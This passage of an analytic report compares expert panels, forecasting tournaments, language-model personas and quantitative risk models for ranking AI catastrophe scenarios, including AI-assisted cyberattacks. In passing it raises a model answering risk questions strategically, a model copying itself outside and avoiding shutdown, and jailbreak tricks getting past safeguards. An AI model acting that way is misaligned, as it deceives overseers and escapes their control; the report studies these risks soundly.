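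Five personas running on the same model are also less independent than five experts. On a set of ransomware questions, the personas' estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw the summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Most of the apparent agreement therefore came from asking one model five times. Lorenz and Fritz advise users to judge uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, which is good advice for human panels too.

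*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion of these panels at a workshop of 22 experts. Participants wanted a substitute for human experts because so few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. The main concern in the paper is circularity, since a model would be estimating the danger from systems like itself. A model that could recognise such questions might answer them strategically, and there would be no outcome to check its answers against. Officials may also trust a language model less than a professor, even where the model forecasts better.

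The unit could still use language models to find ambiguous questions before it takes up any expert's time, even if it doesn't trust the models' estimates. In the ransomware study, both models' estimates of the ransom were far below the humans'. The models' written reasoning showed that most personas had multiplied the average payment by the chance that a victim pays, but the question was only about victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the humans' middle estimate.

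### A panel for the unit

With five scenarios instead of 24, the unit can ask every expert to judge all of them, so it doesn't have to worry that one group of experts is more pessimistic than another. It should ask for a numerical probability and range of deaths for each scenario, and calculate the expected harm itself. Before showing anyone the list, it should ask for the chance that AI contributes to any disaster with more than 10,000 deaths, so that it can compare this overall estimate with the estimates for individual scenarios. The facilitator should circulate reasons as well as numbers, and keep the first-round answers.

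The panel should also include some people who don't work on AI risk, such as hospital engineers and virologists, and the organizers should calculate the ranking with and without their answers. If the top two scenarios change, the ranking depends on who was invited, and officials ought to know that before they spend money based on the results.

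## Using forecasters with a track record

The experts on a panel know their subjects, but most have never seen how their probabilities compare with what happened. In forecasting tournaments, organisers ask hundreds of questions about events a few months away and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. If people who do well on such questions also judge AI catastrophes well, the unit should listen to them first.

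### Keeping score

A tournament question must be worded so that nobody can dispute the answer afterwards. "Will AI agents damage the power grid?" doesn't specify a date, an amount of damage or who decides the answer. The unit could ask instead whether the energy regulator will publish a report by 31 December 2027 that blames an AI agent for a power cut in at least 100,000 homes. Everyone will agree on the answer, but if the regulator is slow or secretive, the answer could be "no" even after a real attack.

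Many tournaments use the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the squares. Someone who gives the power cut a 60 per cent chance scores:

- (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32 if it happens
- (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that is certain and wrong scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Some writers count only one of the two squared errors, which halves every score. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, write out both squared errors for a 60 per cent forecast but print the halved totals, 0.16 and 0.36.

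The Brier score barely penalises forecasters for confusing one small probability with another, which is a serious weakness for anyone interested in catastrophes. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the penalty for the error is 2(q − p)² on average. Saying 50 per cent when the truth is 30 per cent adds a penalty of 0.08. Saying 1 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 adds 0.0000016, about 49,000 times less, although that mistake would make a threat's expected harm look ten times too small. Under a logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the second penalty is only about 59 times smaller than the first. A tournament that uses Brier scores therefore mostly selects people who are good at distinguishing moderate probabilities, such as 30 and 50 per cent.

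### What improved forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project won every year. Thousands of its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012.

Training is the best-tested ingredient. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-year experiment that randomly assigned volunteers to a training module or to none. Welton Chang, who helped to run it, later criticised SATs for pushing every analyst in the same direction. The module taught people to start from comparable past cases and to watch for overconfidence, among other things. The paper reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the four years, which would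 lower a score of 0.40 to about 0.36 or 0.38. That gain is small, but the module took less than an hour, and the British analysts' ACH course produced no measurable gain in accuracy. Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of the module helped.

Mellers and colleagues report that teams beat people working alone in all four years. This is a useful correction to the research on brainstorming, which found that meetings reduced output. Team members shared information and answered each other's questions, but each still gave their own probability.

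The project also put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, called superforecasters, into teams with each other. They stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, whereas their scores should have fallen towards the average if their first-year success had been mostly luck. This is good evidence of skill, though working in elite teams probably helped too. The best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, a benefit that a panel misses if it answers only once.

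Superforecasters could also make finer distinctions than most official scales allow. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10 per cent made the forecasts significantly less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, who worked on this research, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events. This counts against reporting a good forecaster's "1 per cent" and "4 per cent" as the same "remote chance".

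### Repairing and combining the numbers

An analyst can improve some forecasts without consulting anyone. Suppose a forecaster gives four mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3, which sum to 1.2. Subtracting a quarter of the excess, .05, from each gives .15, .25, .35 and .25, which sum to 1.

This correction improves the Brier score by exactly 0.01 whichever outcome occurs. For example, if the third outcome occurs, the score falls from 0.58 to 0.57. The correction always helps because the four errors must add up to the excess, and subtracting their average from each one reduces the sum of their squares. Dividing each number by 1.2 instead can make the score worse. It gives about .17, .25, .33 and .25, which score about 0.60 if the third outcome occurs.

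However, subtraction can reduce a rare event's probability to zero. Suppose an analyst gives a catastrophe a probability of .001, a lesser incident .20 and neither .85. These sum to 1.051, so subtracting a third of the excess from each would put the catastrophe below zero. The usual remedy is to set it to zero and take the rest of the excess from the other two, which removes the threat from the ranking. Dividing each probability by the total leaves the catastrophe at about .00095. The unit should therefore divide, even though subtraction does better on ordinary questions.

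Adjustment and averaging together produced the 61 per cent fall in error in the British ACH trial. The Good Judgment Project used a more elaborate way of averaging. It converted each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and raised the result to a power it had estimated from the data. A power above 1 pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremising.

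If four people give probabilities of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, their plain average is 75 per cent. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9, with a geometric mean of 3.35, or 77 per cent. Extremising this by raising 3.35 to the power 1.5 gives 6.13, or 86 per cent. Extremising makes sense if each person knows something different that points towards "yes", because the group then has more evidence than any member. If all four read the same newspaper article, it only overstates the article's evidence.

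The full method, which also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, beat the plain average of a control group by as much as 60 per cent. The control group was made up of different people, so that figure probably includes the benefits of training and teams. Mellers and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because tournament questions are often about whether something unusual will happen by a deadline, and a forecast of "probably not" is usually right.

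Extremising can reverse a ranking of catastrophes. The unit gave the pathogen release a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the network attack 1 in 20, so their expected deaths were 2,000 and 200. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 changes these chances to about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 84, and the expected deaths to 63 and 48. With a power of 2, the network attack ranks first, with 11 expected deaths to the pathogen release's 2. Nobody has estimated the right power for events this rare, so the unit should not extremise such forecasts.

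### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, applied these methods to the largest threats. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists. They forecast short- and long-term dangers, first alone and then in teams, and tried to persuade each other.

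The widest disagreement was about AI. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. Superforecasters also disagreed with each other. Some put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and estimates among those near zero differed by many orders of magnitude.

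The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them embarrassingly wrong. To support this, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

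A more charitable explanation is that one side may start from how rarely anything has come close to ending humanity, and the other from the argument that AI is unlike anything before it. Four months of discussion can't settle which starting point is right. The experts who stayed may also have cared more about these dangers than their colleagues did, since about half of the experts who began dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

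The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Averaging the two figures gives 10 per cent, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 per cent. When a panel is this divided, the combined estimate depends more on the choice of formula than on almost anything the panel says, so the unit should report the two groups separately.

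### What happened next

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The first three rows of the table below are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

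| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. They all reflect one trend, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

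Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. So for questions about AI progress, the unit should draw the trend line first and then ask forecasters for reasons to depart from it.

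### The form of the question

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 American college graduates, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked, which should worry anyone who asks people for small probabilities. Asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for human extinction, 750,000 times lower, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, 600,000 times lower.

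The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one affected the answers. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of very rare events may draw them towards very long odds. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since experts had mostly thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect is so large that it could still matter at a thousandth of the size.

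The format of the question affects the ranking more than the disagreement between experts and superforecasters does. With eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to 30 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 390,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. AI extinction would then easily outrank the pathogen release, which has 2,000 expected deaths a year. At the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, AI extinction would have between three and four expected deaths a year and rank nearly last. The 272 experts in the Delphi study spread 100 points across levels of harm, which is closer to the percentage question than to the other format, so their high estimates may partly reflect how they were asked.

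Each analyst should therefore give every estimate both as a percentage and as odds, without seeing the first answer while giving the second. An analyst who answers "1 per cent" and later "1 in 50,000" for the same scenario doesn't yet have a usable estimate. Above all, the unit should never ask about one threat in percentages and another in odds.

### AI forecasters

Until recently, the unit would have had to recruit human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems roughly match elite human forecasters on its test.

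Metaculus, a forecasting website, separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = .935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

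Adding more bots made the team less accurate. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Averaging can't make up for most members forecasting poorly, so the unit should select its bots as carefully as its human forecasters.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best humans on political questions. He changed his mind as AI systems took five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the contest's results don't depend on his opinion, and AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second when it closed in September.

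Bots make routine forecasting practical. A small unit could follow several hundred questions and update the forecasts every day, which no human panel would do. The bots have done well on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, but they don't make rare events any easier to forecast.

### A forecast that lasted three months

Even skilled, well-informed forecasters can be wrong about AI very quickly. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published a revision in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their dates had hardly changed and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident.

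In November they dropped those dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. All the forecasters now expect an AI that could replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

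One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, and METR's estimate ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The group also deserves credit for changing their minds in public within days. But most of the unit's five scenarios depend on how capable AI becomes and how soon, so the unit should date its ranking and decide in advance what news would make it redo the ranking.

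### How far the skill carries over

The most direct evidence comes from the XPT, where the correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. So we can't use forecasters' records to decide between the worried side and the sceptics. Forecasting skill could still help with long-term questions, since a real connection would have been hard to detect with only 38 resolved questions and small differences between the groups. In an article on the tournament, Rose Hadshar similarly writes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI, distant dates and unfamiliar kinds of event.

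Some of the skill should carry over to AI threats, because people who update often, look for comparable cases and keep their probabilities coherent will make fewer elementary mistakes about any subject. Starting from how often similar events happen is the most helpful habit on ordinary questions, but it gives little guidance about events that have never happened. It seems to have made forecasters less accurate on the AI questions of 2022.

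Very small estimates have a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out for physicists' assurances that a particle collider wouldn't destroy the Earth. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the probability it produces, the estimate is suspect. In symbols, where A means that the argument is sound:

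P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 0.12 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but admits a 5 per cent chance that their reasoning is wrong and that the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent is right. Their overall estimate becomes 0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.1 per cent, nine times the original. A worried expert who gives the sceptics the same 5 per cent chance of being right only moves from 20 to 19 per cent. Allowing for error in one's own reasoning thus tends to raise tiny probabilities, and a forecaster who gives a tiny probability should explain why their argument is so unlikely to be wrong.

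The unit can reasonably trust forecasters with good records on questions similar to those they were scored on, such as whether a national agency will report a certain kind of cyberattack this year. It has no comparable reason to trust them to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Researchers could test a forecaster's 1 per cent forecasts by collecting 1,000 ordinary questions that received that forecast and checking whether about ten of the events happened. To test forecasts of 1 in 10,000, they would need tens of thousands of questions.

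### Precursor questions

The unit can apply forecasters' skill more directly to its scenarios by asking about events that could lead to them. A precursor question is about one of these earlier steps and will have a clear answer fairly soon. In a conditional forecast, forecasters then estimate how likely the disaster would be if that step occurred, and if it didn't.

For the escaped model, the unit could ask whether an independent testing organisation will report before 2028 that a model copied itself to outside computers and ran there for a week without human help. Suppose forecasters put the chance of such a report at 20 per cent. They put the chance that an escaped model kills more than 10,000 people in 2028 at 0.5 per cent if the report appears and 0.05 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.14 per cent. Anyone who had estimated 1 per cent now has to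 change that number or one of the other three. The analysts have also committed to raising the estimate to 0.5 per cent if the report appears, which makes it harder for them to dismiss it.

A biological example shows why such a commitment matters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, deliberate or accidental, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if a language model matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts didn't expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. By their own numbers, the experts should have multiplied their estimate by five. They also thought that tighter controls on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together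 bring the chance back down to 0.4 per cent.

The conditional forecast is the weak point, because tournaments can score the forecast that a model will pass the test but not the jump from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. People who misjudged the date by five years may have misjudged the jump as well. A conditional forecast also doesn't predict a policy's effect, because governments tend to adopt strict safeguards when they are already frightened. Forecasters could therefore sensibly expect more disasters in the worlds with safeguards than in those without.

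Good precursor questions are hard to find, too. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration spent much of their time looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and narrow the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected it to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

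In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe a procedure in which a team writes scenarios, identifies the forces that drive each one, and lists signals that would show those forces at work. The team turns the signals into questions and keeps those whose answers would most affect a decision. It revises the scenarios as forecasts change and rechecks its assumptions when an answer surprises it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a related process, which the company Cultivate Labs built from intelligence agencies' structured analytic techniques.

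### Joining forecasts to structured techniques

RAND's main proposal of 2026 is more cautious. Stebbins and colleagues want American agencies to add forecasting to the techniques they already use, including scenario planning and red teams, without replacing any. Forecasting would add clear questions and numerical probabilities to the possibilities that scenario work supplies.

Forecasters with a track record are well suited to working with techniques that generate or challenge ideas. For example, a premortem can identify a way for a model to escape, and forecasters can then estimate how likely the first step is. They are less well suited to working with ACH tables, which ignore base rates and supporting evidence. Adding a careful forecast to the table would keep the part of the method that failed, so the forecast should replace the ACH score.

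Agencies might not use the result. The US intelligence community ran its own prediction market, and forecasts from that market and from IARPA's tournaments were often more accurate than traditional analysis. Yet analysts cited them in only about two finished papers a year, and the market has closed. A forecast on a separate website is easy to ignore, so the unit could print the current probability of each precursor beside its scenario in the ranking, with the date it last changed and the probability at which the analysts have agreed to reopen the list.

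## Building a numerical model of a scenario

Even forecasters with good records have never shown that they can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. A quantitative risk model splits a scenario into steps so that nobody has to judge such small probabilities directly. Experts estimate a value and a range for each step, and the analyst combines these into an estimate of harm. The small probability comes from multiplying several larger ones. But the analyst has to find all the steps and work out how errors in them combine.

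### Drawing the scenario

Suppose the unit wants to know how often ransomware attacks on hospitals succeed. In these attacks, criminals lock a hospital's data and demand payment. The analysts could start with a fault tree, like the one for the car that wouldn't start, and work backwards from the harm to its causes.

The top box of the diagram is labelled "hospital loses its data". The three boxes below it are "the attackers get in", "they spread through the network" and "they destroy the backups". An AND gate connects these boxes to the top one because all three must happen. "The attackers get in" has two boxes below it, one for a fake email that fools a member of staff and one for a flaw in the hospital's website. An OR gate connects these two to the box above because either is enough.

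If the email works 10 per cent of the time and the website flaw works 5 per cent of the time, the attackers have a 14.5 per cent chance of getting in by trying both (1 − 0.90 × 0.95). If they then have a 40 per cent chance of spreading and a 35 per cent chance of destroying the backups, the whole attack succeeds 2.0 per cent of the time (0.145 × 0.40 × 0.35).

An event tree instead runs forwards from one event, here the break-in, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. On the same figures, 60 per cent of break-ins stop at the first computer, 26 per cent spread but leave the backups intact, and 14 per cent end with the data lost. An event tree is more useful than a fault tree when some outcomes do much more harm than others.

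Both calculations treat the steps as independent, but a skilled attacker is better at all of them. A Bayesian network can represent this with boxes joined by arrows, where each box has a table of probabilities that depend on the boxes pointing to it. The analysts could add a box for "skilled attacker" with arrows to "spread" and "destroy backups". Suppose half of attackers are skilled, and they succeed at spreading 70 per cent of the time and at destroying backups 60 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time. The average success rates for the two steps are still 40 and 35 per cent. But the same attackers tend to succeed at both, so the chance of both succeeding rises from 14 to 21.5 per cent, and the success rate of the whole attack rises from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent.

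An expert could reach the same answer without the extra box by estimating the chance of destroying the backups *given that the attackers have already spread*. Seven-eighths of the attackers who get that far are skilled, so that chance is 54 per cent. Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer because it uses 35 per cent, the average across all attackers.

### From attacks to dollars

To estimate harm from a success rate, the analysts also need to know how many attacks there are and what each success costs. Suppose criminals attack hospitals ten times a year, 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $10 million a year.

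Now suppose AI makes attacks easier to prepare, so that criminals launch 15 a year, and it also doubles the chance that each way in works. The chance of getting in rises to 28 per cent and the success rate to about 4 per cent. Expected harm becomes 15 × 0.04 × $50 million, or $30 million, of which AI accounts for $20 million.

It would be hard to tell these two estimates apart using one year's record, because most years would pass without a successful attack under either estimate. The share of such years would be 82 per cent without AI and 54 per cent with it.

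The inputs are also uncertain. Suppose the analysts are 90 per cent sure that each of the three factors is within threefold of the truth. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the total is then √3 times as wide as the range for one factor, so the total may be wrong by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. That puts the $30 million estimate between $4.5 million and $200 million. If the errors move together, perhaps because the analysts overrate criminals in general, they don't cancel, and the factor is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, which widens the range to between $1.1 million and $810 million.

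For larger models, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows the uncertainty.

### Nine models of cybercrime

In December 2025, researchers led by SaferAI published the most detailed attempt yet to build numerical models of AI threat scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

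To choose the scenarios, the researchers listed all 560 combinations of attacker type, target type and method type. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power stations, along with near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. They also favoured attacks that had happened often. The final nine range from invoice fraud by an amateur to theft of missile designs by a state.

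Attacks with a history are easier to quantify, but favoring them makes novel attacks less likely to be modeled. Murray and colleagues accept this, and argue that novel attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be true of cybercrime losses, but the argument is much weaker for a unit ranking catastrophes, most of which would be novel.

The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using incident reports and other records, and had a specialist review every model. They also tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer can catch a planted error, though the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

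### From a test score to a break-in

The harder job was to use an AI system's test score to estimate how successful criminals would be with its help. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws), and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each factor, experts estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI would be to complete that step of the attack if a given task were the hardest the AI could reliably solve.

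The answers form a curve, and anyone can read a new estimate off it when a better AI appears, so the model is easy to keep up to date. But the curve is opinion, since nobody has data linking benchmark scores to criminals' success. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on fake emails. The curve also stops at the hardest task, so it can't distinguish between two AI systems that solve every task.

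*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a cruder way to link safety test results to real-world harm. It multiplies the failure rate on the test by how common the situation is in real use and how much harm each failure does. In one collection of about a million real user queries, roughly 1 per cent contained well-known tricks for getting round an AI's safeguards. If such tricks worked on a model 30 per cent of the time in testing, they would succeed in about 0.3 per cent of all queries. The paper offers this only as a guide to the order of magnitude, which seems right given how rough the inputs are.

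### Two panels, two sizes of risk

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues relied on five personas played by a language model.

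On the scenario that both panels judged, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower than the humans'. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk from AI was in places more than ten times the language model's.

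Nobody knows which panel's estimates were more accurate, and both panels made elementary mistakes. The language model sometimes gave a lower estimate of how much an AI would help criminals when that AI could solve a harder task, even though, according to the prompt, it could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, apparently because he or she had overlooked the baseline.

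The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in amateur phishing. The researchers found no general rule about whether AI helps novices or professionals more, and no single factor behind the increases. AI mainly added attackers in some scenarios and raised the success rate or the damage in others.

The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by states, where AI appeared to *reduce* the harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues think part of the reduction arose because the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges.

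An invented example shows how this can happen. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range of $0.1 million to $20 million. The mean, or expected damage, is $4.0 million. If the language model then raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a range of $0.8 million to $2 million, the expected damage falls by about two-thirds, to $1.3 million.

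The uncertainty was wide and generally grew with the AI's ability. In the humans' scenario, the average simulated total was higher than at least three-quarters of the individual totals, so a minority of very bad outcomes largely determined the expected harm. The researchers say their method doesn't capture such extremes well and recommend modeling them separately. All four types of factor contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on only one of them wouldn't reduce it much.

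Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help to prioritise risks. Their warning about the figures is easier to accept than their view on prioritising. Changing the panel changed the result for one scenario by more than a factor of ten in places, and the other eight scenarios have no human estimates for comparison. If the language model understates some scenarios more than others, the ranking may be wrong as well as the totals.

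Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) later used a similar model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare the danger levels at which AI companies promise stronger safeguards. They acknowledged supplying most of the inputs for cyberattacks themselves. Even the harm done without AI was uncertain. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. For biological attacks, the researchers found the evidence too thin to support any number. The unit therefore can't yet use this method to decide between its pathogen and network-attack scenarios.

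### The nuclear record

Nuclear engineers have used such models for half a century. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Enough accidents have happened since then to roughly compare estimated and actual accident rates.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. It concludes that safety analyses had underestimated the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by about a hundredfold. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies of past accidents have found dramatic underestimates.

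The unit shouldn't multiply its own results by 100 because of this. With only four accidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the observed rate to two and a half times that rate by chance alone. The accident record also mixes old and new designs, whereas a safety analysis usually covers a single plant. But these problems are too small to explain a hundredfold gap, and the errors are in the same direction.

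Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the standard calculation can't account for the link between a reactor's protections and the events they are supposed to handle. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. An analyst who multiplied the chance of a power cut by the chance that the generators happened to fail would have got a far smaller number than the chance of one large earthquake offshore.

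Supporters of modelling can point to nuclear power and aviation, where safety has improved greatly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* credits modelling with part of that improvement. This is plausible, because engineers can use a model to decide which pump to duplicate even if its estimate of total risk is badly wrong. But regulation, training and design improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much the models contributed. The paper also examined five industries and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events, rather than relying on a low estimate alone.

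### Does splitting a question help?

Psychologists have tested whether splitting a problem into parts helps people estimate quantities that can be looked up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 people problems either whole or in parts. People answered more accurately when the problems were split, especially on subjects they knew little about.

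In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) then looked for cases where splitting a problem into parts fails. They gave 280 people ten problems, some whole and some in parts. The table shows the typical error as a ratio, so 10 means ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest | 45.7 | 6.9 |
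| Area of the United States | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's trousers made a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The first six quantities run into the millions or billions, and splitting helped with five of them. The other four are small, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them.

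MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as approximately 20-fold. They got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other and taking the median. Dividing the ratios, which is the usual meaning of "20-fold", gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still a large gain for so little work.

Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants into parts failed because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, which gave them more chances to be wrong. AI threat models may have the same problem. The experts on the SaferAI panel disagreed most about the number of attackers and the damage, so those parts may not be much easier to judge than the whole. The experiment also used large quantities, not tiny probabilities, so its main result may not apply to AI threats.

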